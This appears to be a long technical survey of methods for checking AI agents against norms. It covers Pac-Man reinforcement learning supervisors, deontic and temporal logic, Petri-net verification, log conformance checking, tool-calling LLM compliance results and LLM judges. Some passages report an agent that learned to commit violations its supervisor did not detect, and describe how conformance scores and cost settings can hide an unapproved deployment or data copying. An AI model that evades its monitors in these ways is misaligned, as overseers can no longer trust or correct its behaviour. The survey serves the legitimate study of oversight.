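### Training the agent to comply

An experiment with permissions suggested that the agent's learning can work against the supervisor. An "all-or-nothing" norm forbade Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat any number. In 1,000 games, it broke this norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In another version, a violation permitted Pac-Man to eat only ghosts of the same colour, and it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

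Neufeld and colleagues describe these violation rates as significantly higher than under the plain vegan norm. They attribute the increase to the extra reward from eating permitted ghosts, which influenced the learning component and led Pac-Man into more situations where it could not avoid a violation. This is plausible, but Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts under the plain norm, and a difference between 43 and 55 or 57 in a thousand games could easily be chance.

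*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Emeric Neufeld's 2023 dissertation, provides stronger evidence. The supervisor blocked forbidden actions during training so that the agent would practise only compliant play. This worked under perfect conditions. When the game contained states with no compliant action or other edge cases, blocking was either ineffective or backfired, with the agent learning to commit violations that the supervisor did not detect. This could happen through the gap at the power pellet, where eating a ghost earns 200 points and triggers no rule. Training can reinforce this behaviour in an agent that can't get those points any other way.

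The dissertation therefore compares two other uses of the supervisor. *Online compliance checking* applies the filter described so far to an agent that has finished training. *Norm-guided reinforcement learning* instead trains the agent on two objectives, its original task and compliance, and penalises it whenever it breaks a norm. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor supports this training by building a logical theory for every state from the facts, the norms and constraints on which actions exclude each other. The prover's conclusions from this theory determine which actions comply.

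Reinforcement learning takes later penalties into account when it values earlier actions, so a norm-guided agent can in principle learn to stay out of corridors where it would have to eat a ghost, which a filter that looks at one move cannot do. But training gives the agent only a tendency to comply. Nothing blocks it from taking a forbidden action, and it must be retrained when the norms change. Neufeld concludes from experiments with both methods that they are effective but flawed, and that they work best together. Even then, the filter's guarantee covers only the individual choice, so how often a trained agent will reach a state without compliant options has to be measured.

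Later work has changed parts of this design. The dissertation adds a count of violations to the training penalty to overcome some of the method's limits. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaces the logic with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that fit the given rules. Weak constraints are rules that a solution may break for a penalty, which suits states where the agent cannot comply with every norm. The paper tests this encoding on the same Pac-Man norms, again over 1,000 games. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), also on norms for learning agents, presents an end-to-end pipeline.

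### Obligations that arise from a violation

If some violations are unavoidable, the norms should cover what happens next. A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only because another norm has been violated. For the deployment agent, it might be "if you have deployed without approval, withdraw the release within ten minutes". The standard puzzle is James Forrester's "gentle murder" from 1984. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Given that Smith does murder Jones, we want to conclude that he should do it gently without concluding that the murder was permissible. This is difficult in simple deontic logics, and the same puzzle arises in Petri-net notations for norms.

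Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man the equally odd rule that if it eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tried the rule on a state from their violation records, in which one scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and another is around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and any of these could lead to it eating a ghost.

| Action | "Do not eat ghosts" | "If you eat one, stand still" |
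|---|---|---|
| East | violated | violated |
| West | violated | violated |
| Stop | violated | satisfied |

With the additional rule, the supervisor recommends only stopping, because stopping violates one norm instead of two. It still files a violation report, since the original prohibition still applies. The researchers demonstrated this on the one recorded state, not in a batch of games.

The dissertation distinguishes two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation. In a *sub-ideal* case such as the gentle murder, the agent should break the first norm only when it has no choice, and obeying the second makes the violation less bad. In a *compensatory* case, obeying the second norm makes up for violating the first. Many legal rules are compensatory, and one of them started a dispute about whether temporal logic can express norms at all.

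### Whether temporal logic can express norms

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, imagines a privacy law with three sections. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it. The third allows only those with permission to collect personal information to collect medical information.

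Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the illegal collection of the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal too, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

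To write the law in linear temporal logic (LTL), he translates "forbidden" as "never" and "permitted" as "eventually". The reason for the second translation is that deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and "eventually *p*" likewise means "not never *p*". He adds an operator ⊗, where *p* ⊗ *q* means that *p* always holds or else *q* makes up for a failure of *p*, at the same step or later. The organisation's conduct then satisfies all four resulting formulas:

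| Formula | Why the conduct satisfies it |
|---|---|
| not *order* → ((not *collect*) ⊗ *destroy*) | The organisation destroyed what it had collected. |
| *order* → **F** *collect* | There was no order. |
| **G**(not *collect*) → **G**(not *medical*) | It did collect personal information, so the condition is false. |
| **F** *collect* → **F** *medical* | It collected both. |

The formulas thus classify the conduct as legal, although the lawyers agreed that it was not.

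In a short reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. Permission to do something doesn't mean that one will eventually do it, so the second and fourth formulas misstate the law. The third is wrong as well, because it stops restricting medical information as soon as someone collects personal information. Instead of translating each norm, they describe which runs comply:

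- Fully compliant: **G**(*order* or (not *collect* and not *medical*)).
- Weakly compliant, with every illegal collection made good: **F**(not *order* and *collect*) and **G**((not *order* and *collect*) → **F** *destroy*) and **G**(not *order* → not *medical*).
- Violating: **F**(not *order* and (*medical* or (*collect* and not **F** *destroy*))).

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes, and the organisation's run is a violation because it collected medical information without an order.

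Like "eventually delete the data", "eventually destroy" sets no deadline, so a monitor cannot find a violation in any log while the organisation is operating. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit.

Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that his example defeats only one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that one could sort all possible runs into legal and illegal ones and write formulas to match. But he considers that useless, because people would first have to work out which norms apply when and which runs violate them, which is the reasoning the formalisation was supposed to do.

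Neufeld points out that the two sides are partly answering different questions. An *explicit* representation would be an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that", while an *implicit* one is a formula that picks out the compliant runs. The dissertation argues that an explicit representation is impossible. If "*p* is obligatory" means **G** *p*, the obvious candidate, then a violated obligation would be **G** *p* together with "not *p*", which is a contradiction. But an obligation has to remain in force when it is violated, because otherwise nothing would trigger a contrary-to-duty obligation.

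Norms can be represented implicitly within limits, and an implicit representation is enough for checking a trace. Neufeld gives an algorithm that converts a set of norms in a deontic logic into an LTL specification of compliant behaviour. This partly answers Governatori's complaint, since a program now does the sorting. Existing methods for training agents under LTL constraints can also use the specification, and some of them maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

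The algorithm works only for certain sets of norms. According to the dissertation, others cannot be represented in LTL. It demonstrates this with a second game, in which a travelling merchant collects resources and crosses a forest. Checking such norms requires either keeping a norm reasoner running beside the agent or accepting a formula that captures only part of them.

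## Petri nets that model the norms themselves

The supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments takes its norms as given, but a set of norms can itself be faulty. Two norms may contradict each other, or one may depend on a condition that never occurs. A designer can look for such faults by translating the norms into a Petri net and examining the markings it can reach. A complete search can prove properties of the norms but not of the agent, which is either absent from the net or appears only as a token.

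Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation ...*, apply this idea to a care robot. A competent adult patient refuses the medicine the robot brings her. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again at once. Accepting respects her autonomy but may leave her without treatment she needs. Under their rules, the choice depends on the risk of physical harm, which the robot estimates from the severity of her illness and her mental condition.

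### Rules as places and transitions

"High risk" has no sharp boundary, so the rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, if the robot rates the severity of an illness at 6 out of 10, "severity is medium" might be true to degree 0.7 and "severity is high" to degree 0.3.

A fuzzy Petri net represents such rules as follows.

- Each statement becomes a place, and a token in that place carries the statement's degree of truth.
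- Each rule becomes a transition, with arrows from the places for its conditions and an arrow to the place for its conclusion.
- Each transition has a certainty factor between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly the experts believe the rule.

When a transition fires, the net computes

truth of the conclusion = lowest truth among the conditions × certainty factor.

Suppose "severity is high" is true to degree 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8. The rule that derives high risk from these two conditions has a certainty factor of 0.9, so "risk is high" is true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

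Before the translation, Dyoub and Lisi split every rule that contains an "or", so that each rule has one conclusion and joins its conditions only with "and". This turns their six rules into twelve. Nine derive the risk from the severity and the mental condition. The other three determine the action, which is to accept if the risk is low, try again later if it is medium, and try again at once if it is high. The resulting net has twelve places and twelve transitions.

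Kouzehgar, Badamchizadeh and Khanmohammadi (2013) had already used this method in *Fuzzy Petri Nets for Human Behavior Verification and Validation*. They used a questionnaire to build fuzzy rules about how professors and students interact, then searched the corresponding net for errors.

### Finding faulty rules

Dyoub and Lisi look for four kinds of structural error using a reachability graph, which has a node for each marking the net can reach and an arrow for each firing that leads from one marking to another. The search treats each place as either filled or empty and does not use the degrees of truth.

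- **Missing rules.** If a rule needs P3 but nothing ever supplies P3, its transition cannot fire and does not appear in the graph. A conclusion that no other rule uses is also suspicious, unless it is one of the robot's actions.
- **Circular rules.** If P1 leads to P2, P2 to P3, and P3 back to P1, the graph contains a loop, and the reasoning may never end.
- **Redundant rules.** "P1 and P3 give P2" adds nothing if the rule base already contains "P1 gives P2".
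- **Contradictory rules.** The net can fill both the place for a statement and the place for its negation.

The definition of redundancy does not mention certainty factors, so deleting a "redundant" rule could weaken a conclusion. Suppose "P1 and P3 give P2" has a factor of 0.9 and "P1 gives P2" has a factor of 0.5. If P1 and P3 are both fully true, the more specific rule supports P2 to degree 0.9, but deleting it as redundant would leave only the general rule, which supports P2 to degree 0.5.

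Dyoub and Lisi illustrate a contradiction with three rules:

- *r1*: P1 and P2 give P3.
- *r2*: P3 and P4 give P5.
- *r3*: P1 and P2 and P4 give not-P5.

Such rules could arise at the company with the deployment agent. Let P1 mean that the tests have passed, P2 that one reviewer has signed, P3 that the release is approved, P4 that it changes the payment system, and P5 that the agent must deploy it today. One employee wrote *r1* and *r2* so that approved payment changes go live quickly. Another wrote *r3* so that a payment change with only one signature waits for a second. The conditions of *r2* and *r3* have only P4 in common, so someone reading the list could easily miss the conflict.

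Suppose P1, P2 and P4 are true. A fact stays true after someone draws a conclusion from it, so each firing should leave its input tokens in place.

| Rule that fires | Filled places afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | P1, P2, P4 |
| *r1* | P1, P2, P3, P4 |
| *r2* | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |
| *r3* | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, not-P5 |

The last marking contains both P5 and not-P5, so the agent must both deploy the release today and not deploy it. If firing removed tokens, as in the earlier deployment net, *r1* would use up the tokens in P1 and P2, and *r3* could no longer fire. The conflict would then appear as two runs that start from the same marking and reach opposite conclusions. Certainty factors do not remove the conflict. With a factor of 0.9 for each rule, P5 is true to degree 0.81 and not-P5 to degree 0.9.

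Removing any one of the three rules would end this conflict, and the graph does not show which one is wrong. Dyoub and Lisi call *r3* the inconsistent rule and recommend removing inconsistent rules. In the deployment example, however, *r3* is the safeguard, and the company would probably rather change *r1* to require two signatures for payment changes.

The conflict also depends on the starting marking. If P1 and P2 are true but P4 is not, only *r1* fires and no conflict arises. Proving that a rule base is free of contradictions therefore requires running the net from every combination of facts that could occur.

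### The patient who refuses her medicine

Dyoub and Lisi report that their twelve rules contain no structural errors. They describe the reachability graph from one starting marking, in which severity is low and the patient's mental condition is good. From this marking, the net derives low risk and the decision to accept the patient's refusal. Only two of the twelve transitions fire in this run, so it cannot show that the other ten are free of errors.

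The rest is easy to do by hand in this case. Three levels of severity and three of mental condition make nine combinations. Each of the nine risk rules covers exactly one combination, and each level of risk leads to exactly one action. The rules therefore always recommend a single action, as long as only one level of severity and one level of mental condition are true.

With fuzzy inputs, the net often derives more than one risk level. If the severity is partly medium and partly high and the mental condition is good, it derives both low and medium risk, and the recommendations to accept the refusal and to try again later. This is normal in a fuzzy system, although Dyoub and Lisi remark that two levels of the same property occurring together may indicate an inconsistency. Their Python risk module merges the results into one percentage, a step the net does not contain. They had not yet finished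 implementing the complete decision system.

Rules without structural errors can still be bad rules, so Dyoub and Lisi also compare the model with a reference that they discussed with domain experts. This comparison, which they call validation, found more than the structural check did. Unlike the original model, the reference includes the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The original rules make the robot accept a refusal whenever the immediate risk is low, while the reference rules make it try again later if the long-term consequences are medium or high. For example, someone who skips a tablet for high blood pressure may be in little danger that day, so the original robot would leave her alone. Searching the original net could not have revealed this omission, because the net has no place representing long-term consequences.

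After adding the missing factor and the missing rule, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests. The reference requires "risk is high" to be true to a degree above 0.7 for the severely ill patient described above, and the model passes with 0.72. In the second test, the patient has an illness of medium severity (0.9), a good mental condition (0.8) and medium long-term consequences (0.8), and "try again later" should also be true to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and conclude that the model still contains errors.

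Their calculation leaves out the certainty factor of the last rule. With that factor, the steps are:

1. Low risk: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
2. Try again later: the lower of 0.64 and 0.8, times 0.8, which is 0.512.

The model fails either way, but it is probably not to blame. Even if all three inputs were fully true, two factors of 0.8 would multiply to only 0.64, so no patient of this kind could reach 0.7. The reference contains both factors, so its rules fail its own test, and someone has to ask the experts which of their numbers they meant.

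### Giving violations a place of their own

The care robot's net does not model rule violations. High risk leads immediately to another attempt, and no transition represents the robot ignoring the risk and leaving the room.

Daskalopulu encountered the same problem in an early study of contracts, *Model Checking Contractual Protocols* (2001). She modelled a sale with one Petri net for the seller's view and one for the purchaser's, and a program combined them by matching shared events such as "goods accepted". A model checker then confirmed several properties, including that the seller cannot withdraw the goods after offering them and before the purchaser accepts, and that the transaction can always return to its initial state.

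A real seller can withdraw the goods, but the net excludes this because it contains only the steps that the contract provides for. Daskalopulu observes that such a model "conceals the distinction between ideal and actual behaviour", since obligations and prohibitions are only implicit in it. She adds that checking a net against a list of requirements cannot establish that either is correct or complete. In her experiments with natural gas supply contracts, finding out what the procedure was proved harder than modelling it, because its parts could be scattered over a long document.

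In later notations, the agent can break a norm, and the net records the violation. In *Norm Compliance Checking*, Jiang, Dignum and colleagues (2013) translate sets of related norms, which they call Norm Nets, into coloured Petri nets. Tokens represent agents in particular roles, and transitions represent their actions. Each norm gets two additional places, "complied" and "violated", and one of them receives a token depending on whether the agent acts before the deadline.

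| Norm | The agent acts in time | The deadline passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | complied | violated |
| Prohibition | violated | complied |

Three operators connect the norms. AND requires compliance with both, and OR offers a choice between them. OE activates the second norm only if an agent has violated the first, which suits sanctions and other contrary-to-duty obligations. The Norm Net as a whole also has "complied" and "violated" places, whose contents follow from those of the individual norms.

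Jiang and colleagues follow the net's marking through a given sequence of events and check whether a token reaches a "violated" place. They can also search the whole state space for a path that never violates a norm. If no such path exists, the norms are inconsistent.

Suppose the deployment agent must release a security fix before midnight and must not deploy anything until a freeze ends at noon tomorrow. Deploying tonight violates the prohibition, and waiting past midnight violates the obligation. Every path contains a violation, so the company has to change one of the norms. If the freeze ended at six this evening, the agent could wait until then and comply with both.

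Where the search starts affects whether it detects a conflict. In a larger net, the security fix may never arrive, and a path on which it never arrives violates no norm. A search from the beginning would therefore find a compliant path even if the norms conflict every time a fix arrives. Jiang and colleagues also allow searches between two chosen markings, so a search can start right after the fix arrives. A careful designer would run such a search for every situation that triggers an obligation.

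Their two-page paper contains no measurements and leaves an automatic translator to future work. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Organizational Compliance* (2015), extends the approach with algorithms for the translation and for detecting conflicts between norms, and applies it to customs declarations and food imports.

### Puzzles and dilemmas

*A Petri Net-Based Notation for Normative Modeling* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) represents norms with Logic Programming Petri Nets and tests them on puzzles that logicians use to test such notations. These nets add logical connections to the usual places and transitions. An ordinary transition represents an event, such as starting to cross a road, while a logical connection represents something that holds by definition, such as the fact that killing gently is killing. Violations and satisfactions of norms have their own nodes.

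One of the puzzles is due to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences could be true together, but in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction. Jones ought to tell, because he ought to go and ought to tell if he goes, yet he also ought not to tell, because he doesn't go.

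The net for the same sentences contains no contradiction. Jones violates the obligation to go by not going, which brings the prohibition on telling into force. He also satisfies the conditional obligation, because "if he goes, he tells" is true when he stays home. The net produces no obligation to tell, because being obliged to go is not the same as going.

Sileno and colleagues point out that their notation does not include the step from "ought to go" and "ought to tell if he goes" to "ought to tell". They regard the notation as a neutral starting point to which others can add principles. That seems reasonable, but if Jones asks at breakfast what he ought to do today, a good answer is "go, and tell them you are coming", and the net gives only "go".

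The French research project ETHICAA used Petri nets to model moral dilemmas. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) represent each value as a token, which is consumed when a decision violates that value. Their first example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless the agent pushes a fat man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him consumes the token for "thou shalt not kill". If the agent does nothing, the trolley reaches the five people and the token for "minimize casualties" is consumed.

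In the other version, the agent can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the net, switching betrays neither value, although someone dies. Boissier and colleagues did not connect "thou shalt not kill" to the switch because they considered only the action itself, and moving a switch is not killing. They acknowledge that switching does betray the value if one also counts the consequences, and one then has to draw the arrow differently. The net thus works out what follows from a moral view that its designers have already built into it.

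Treating values as tokens also seems to prevent an agent from betraying the same value twice, although a real agent that has lied once can lie again. In a third model, an agent monitors a diabetic patient who has eaten sweets, and it can do nothing, warn the patient or tell the physician. Doing nothing and warning the patient both betray "thou shalt not lie", since the agent keeps the information from the physician. If the agent warns the patient and the patient eats sweets again, the net only allows the agent to tell the physician. Boissier and colleagues justify this by the danger to the patient's health, but it also seems to happen because the other two options need a token that is already gone. The "violated" places of Norm Nets are better suited to recording violations, because an agent can act without a clean record.

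### How large the nets become

All these methods require searching through a net's markings, and a net can have a great many. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can always decide whether a given marking is reachable in a plain Petri net with no limit on the number of tokens. But results from 2019 and 2021 together show that this problem is Ackermann-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

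Checking whether a violation is possible usually requires only determining whether the net can put at least one token in a "violated" place, whatever the other places contain. This problem, called coverability, is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the net. That is far better than Ackermann growth, but still too much for large nets.

Many norm nets avoid these extremes because each place holds at most one token. A net with *n* places then has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> markings, or 4,096 for the care robot's twelve-place net. That net reaches far fewer, since each of the nine combinations of severity and mental condition leads to only two firings. But Dyoub and Lisi chose two risk factors to keep the example simple. Ten factors with three levels each would produce 59,049 starting combinations.

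Pelletier, Lesire and colleagues (2022) present a program called SkiNet in *A Petri Net Generation Tool for the Verification of Skillset-based Autonomous Systems*. SkiNet translates a description of a robot's skills into a Petri net and checks, for example, whether a skill can become permanently unusable. Generating and checking the net for part of the control software of a four-legged robot took less than a minute, and none of their tests took more than a few minutes. They nevertheless call the size of the state space their biggest difficulty, because it grows exponentially with the number of skills and resources. Coloured nets would not help with this, because they are more compact to draw but have just as many markings.

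Model checkers can reduce the problem by storing sets of states in compressed form, and Daskalopulu notes that such checkers have handled systems with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states. A few dozen norms for a single agent are probably manageable, but the regulations of a whole industry, with many agents acting at once, may not be.

### The agent outside the net

Pelletier and colleagues found a fault in the robot's control software. If the robot lost power or switched to manual control while walking, its status remained "busy", and it could not start any skill again. The result applied to the robot itself because engineers generate the net and the control program from the same description, but Pelletier and colleagues have not yet proved that the net and the running program behave alike. A learned policy has no such description, and a net of the norms does not supply one.

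*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models both norms and behaviour to make the gap between them precise. A Petri net represents what the agents can do. A separate policy records what they have the legal power or the duty to do, and every action updates this record. In the paper's example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, the policy removes the broker's power to sell. But if the owner has already given the instruction to sell and the goods are still in the shop, the broker can sell them anyway.

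Marino and colleagues prove that the policy does not affect what the agents can do. In their model an action may change the record, but no entry in the record prevents an action. Any sequence of actions possible under one policy is therefore possible under every other. Rewriting the norms changes which sales count as illegitimate, but the broker can still make all of them. Preventing a sale requires changing the net of actions, for instance by making bankruptcy consume the token that the broker needs for a sale, which in reality would mean locking the shop.

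The same holds for the care robot. Checking the corrected rules would amount to checking the robot's decisions if its program consisted only of those rules, but if a trained neural network makes the decisions, the rules are only a standard that the network may not meet. The same rule net and the same proof that the rules are consistent apply to a robot that follows the rules and to one that accepts every refusal.

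## Replaying an agent's log on a Petri net

A proof that a set of norms is consistent does not show whether the agent follows them. If the company that deployed the agent has kept a log of its actions, it can check afterwards by replaying the log on a Petri net of the required procedure and noting where the net would not have allowed an action. Process analysts call this conformance checking and developed it for business procedures such as handling insurance claims. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), every such technique compares a log of real runs with a model of the intended process to find where a run departs from the model. The company can use these departures to compute a score called fitness. The method does not require access to the agent's internals.

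### Token replay

Suppose each release must go through four steps in a fixed order. As a Petri net, the procedure is a chain, with the transitions in italics and the places between them:

Start → *request* → Requested → *approve* → Approved → *execute* → Executed → *record* → End

Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, replay a log on such a net as follows.

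1. Put one token in Start.
2. Fire the transitions in the order in which the log lists them.
3. If a transition lacks an input token, add the token, count it as missing, and fire the transition anyway.
4. After the last event, remove a token from End (adding one first if End is empty) and count the tokens left in the net as remaining.

The score is then

fitness = ½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced),

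where the first token in Start counts as produced and the one removed from End counts as consumed. For a log of many runs, each count is the total over all of them.

Suppose the log for one release reads "request, execute, record", with no approval.

| Step | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| *request* | 2 | 1 | 0 | Requested |
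| *execute* | 3 | 2 | 1 | Requested, Executed |
| *record* | 4 | 3 | 1 | Requested, End |
| (remove from End) | 4 | 4 | 1 | Requested |

One token was missing and one remains, so the fitness is ½ (1 − ¼) + ½ (1 − ¼) = 0.75.

### Why 0.75 does not measure seriousness

The agent deployed software that nobody had approved, yet the run scored 0.75, which suggests mostly compliant behavior. Other logs for the same net show that the score has little to do with whether this violation occurred.

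| Log of one release | Missing | Remaining | Produced and consumed (each) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request, approve, execute, record | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| request, execute, approve, record | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| request, execute, record | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| request, approve, execute | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Skipping the approval lowers the score as much as skipping the paperwork. If the reviewer approves the release only after it is live, the score rises to 0.80, although the agent has still broken the norm. An agent that has made its request and is correctly waiting for an answer gets the lowest score, because replay treats every log as a finished run.

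Fitness also depends on the length of the procedure. In a chain of *n* steps, skipping one gives a fitness of 1 − 1/*n*, so a missing approval gives a fitness of 0.75 in a procedure of four steps and 0.95 in one of twenty. Pooling many runs hides violations further. In an example that Rozinat and van der Aalst constructed, an insurer handles 1,459 claims and must consult an expert on the 252 high-value ones. It fails to do so for 51 of them, about one in five, but the log's fitness is still 0.995.

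The token counts are more useful than the fitness score. In the insurance example, 51 tokens remain in the place before the expert's step and 51 are missing from the place after it. In the company's net, a missing token in Approved means a release went live without prior approval. The company could raise an alarm on that count alone.

Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that the fault may lie with the insurance model rather than the staff, because the model has no path that skips the expert. Once they add one, the log fits perfectly. They leave the final interpretation to someone who knows the business. Adding the path is sensible if the model is meant to describe how people work, but if it states a norm, the change permits the violations, so they no longer count as violations.

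A fitness of 1 can also be misleading. Before replaying a log, Rozinat and van der Aalst delete every event that has no counterpart in the net. If the agent copies customer data between *execute* and *record*, and the net has no transition for copying, the run still scores 1. Their separate measure of log coverage would reveal the problem, because only four of the five events have a counterpart.

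Some steps, such as a telephone call, leave no log entry. The net can include them as invisible transitions, which the program fires whenever doing so enables the next logged event. If the reviewer approves releases by phone and the company models approval as an invisible transition, the program will fire it whenever the next event requires an approval, so replay cannot detect that one was missing.

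Finally, a net that allows every action in any order fits every log. Rozinat and van der Aalst therefore also measure how much behaviour a net allows that never occurs in the log. This criterion is doubtful for norms, since a rule for emergencies can be good even if the log contains no emergency. It would be better to invent a few runs that break the norm and check that they don't fit the net.

### Alignments

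Alignments have largely replaced token replay as the standard method, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes them as the state of the art. An alignment pairs the log with a complete run of the net, step by step, leaving a gap on one side wherever the two do not match.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | request | (gap) | execute | record |
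| Net | request | approve | execute | record |

Many alignments are usually possible, so the analyst assigns a penalty to each kind of mismatch, and a program searches for an alignment with the lowest total. With a penalty of 1 per gap, this alignment has a total of 1, and it directly identifies *approve* as the missing step. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) explains how to convert the total to a fitness between 0 (the highest possible total) and 1 (no penalty). If nothing matched, there would be seven gaps, three for the log and four for the net, so the fitness here is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, which differs from the other method's score for the same violation.

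The costs seem to offer a way to express seriousness. The company could charge 100 for a missing approval and 1 for anything else. A run with no approval would then cost 100. But if the reviewer approves the release after it has gone live, there are two ways to explain the log:

- The approval is missing before *execute*, and there is a superfluous one after it. This costs 101.
- The execution before the approval is superfluous, and there is one missing after it. This costs 2.

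The program selects the lower-cost explanation, so the result omits the high-cost violation. To prevent this, the company would have to assign a high cost to a superfluous execution too. Alignments are good at locating departures from the procedure, but people still have to decide how serious each one is and check that the costs work as intended.

Alignments are also slow to compute. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) returns to token replay because the newer methods scale poorly, especially on long traces. An agent that makes thousands of tool calls in one run produces such traces.

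### Logs of several agents

With several agents, the log mixes their actions, and the net has to cover every way they can interleave. In *Compositional Conformance Checking of Nested Petri Nets and Event Logs of Multi-Agent Systems*, Mecheraoui, Carrasquel and Lomazova (2020) show how to split the problem using nested Petri nets, in which tokens can themselves be Petri nets. An outer "system net" might model the company's release pipeline, and each deployment agent would be a token in it with its own small net. An agent and the system can each take a step alone, or they can take one jointly.

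The projection of a log onto an agent or the system net keeps only that component's part in the events. Mecheraoui and colleagues state a theorem that a log fits the whole net perfectly if and only if

1. each event corresponds to a kind of step that the net contains,
2. the projection onto the system net fits the system net perfectly, and
3. the projection onto each agent fits that agent's net perfectly.

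The company could then check each agent separately and see which one departed from its procedure. The theorem assumes that every agent in the log corresponds to a token in the net and that agents never appear, disappear or multiply during a run. That excludes agents that start copies of themselves. The log must also record which agents took part in each event. The theorem covers only perfect fit, so it can't be used to combine the scores of two agents that each score 0.9. The paper contains no experiments.

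The proof also seems to need a further assumption, which would be met if joint and solitary steps had different names. Suppose an agent must first sign a release jointly with the system and then sign it again alone, and both steps are labelled "sign" in the agent's net. If the agent signs alone first, its projection is still "sign, sign", and the system's projection still contains one joint step. All three conditions hold, but the whole net does not allow this order.

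### Conformance checking for language-model agents

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply conformance checking to language-model agents that call tools. They write the procedure as rules in temporal logic instead of a Petri net. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all rules).

Elkoussy and Perez derive the rules for each task from the run of a program that carries out the procedure correctly. The rules cover the order, number and arguments of calls, and the choice between branches. The tools have names such as "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, and each task needs between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models each made 360 runs without intervention and 360 in a "block-and-warn" setting. In that setting, a program blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it.

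| Model | Compliance | Global order checks passed | Correct answers | Compliance with block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62% | 99% | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 69% | 43% | 0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45% | 83% | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29% | 51% | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15% | 94% | 0.823 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 11% | 33% | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 12% | 56% | 0.867 |

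Every model did worst on the global order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always got the right answer but passed only 15% of these checks, a problem that looking only at its answers would not have revealed. It is less clear how many of these failures matter. Elkoussy and Perez attribute some of them to agents making several calls at once when the procedure requires one after another. That is harmless for two independent look-ups but serious for an approval and a deployment. The compliance score, like fitness, also depends on the choice of weights.

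Warnings helped five of the seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they could no longer recover from a mistake.

In a second experiment, agents answered questions about where to find functions and classes in software projects. A "grounding" rule, meant to catch agents that answer from memory, required every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in a tool's output. Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a language model that read the whole trace and judged whether it supported the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because the rule classed 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge only 6.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

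Elkoussy and Perez's figures do not support their inference that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the rule, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of traces. Actual agreement was low enough to imply that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. The rule also passes any refusal to answer, since a refusal contains no file paths to check.

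### Language models as judges

A program can check rules of this kind only if it can recognise the events they refer to. A norm such as "do not make deceptive claims about a product" does not refer to such an event, and having a language model read the transcript may be the only affordable way to check it at scale.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses two such judges. The paper simulates agents that compete in advertising on social media, answering chatbot users or fishing in a shared lake. Half of each population is disposed to misbehave. The agents receive plain-language norms, adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising policies, and can report each other for violations.

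- The *post-hoc judge*, gpt-5-mini, reads an agent's actions and its written reasoning over the last three rounds. Its verdicts serve as the ground truth of the study.
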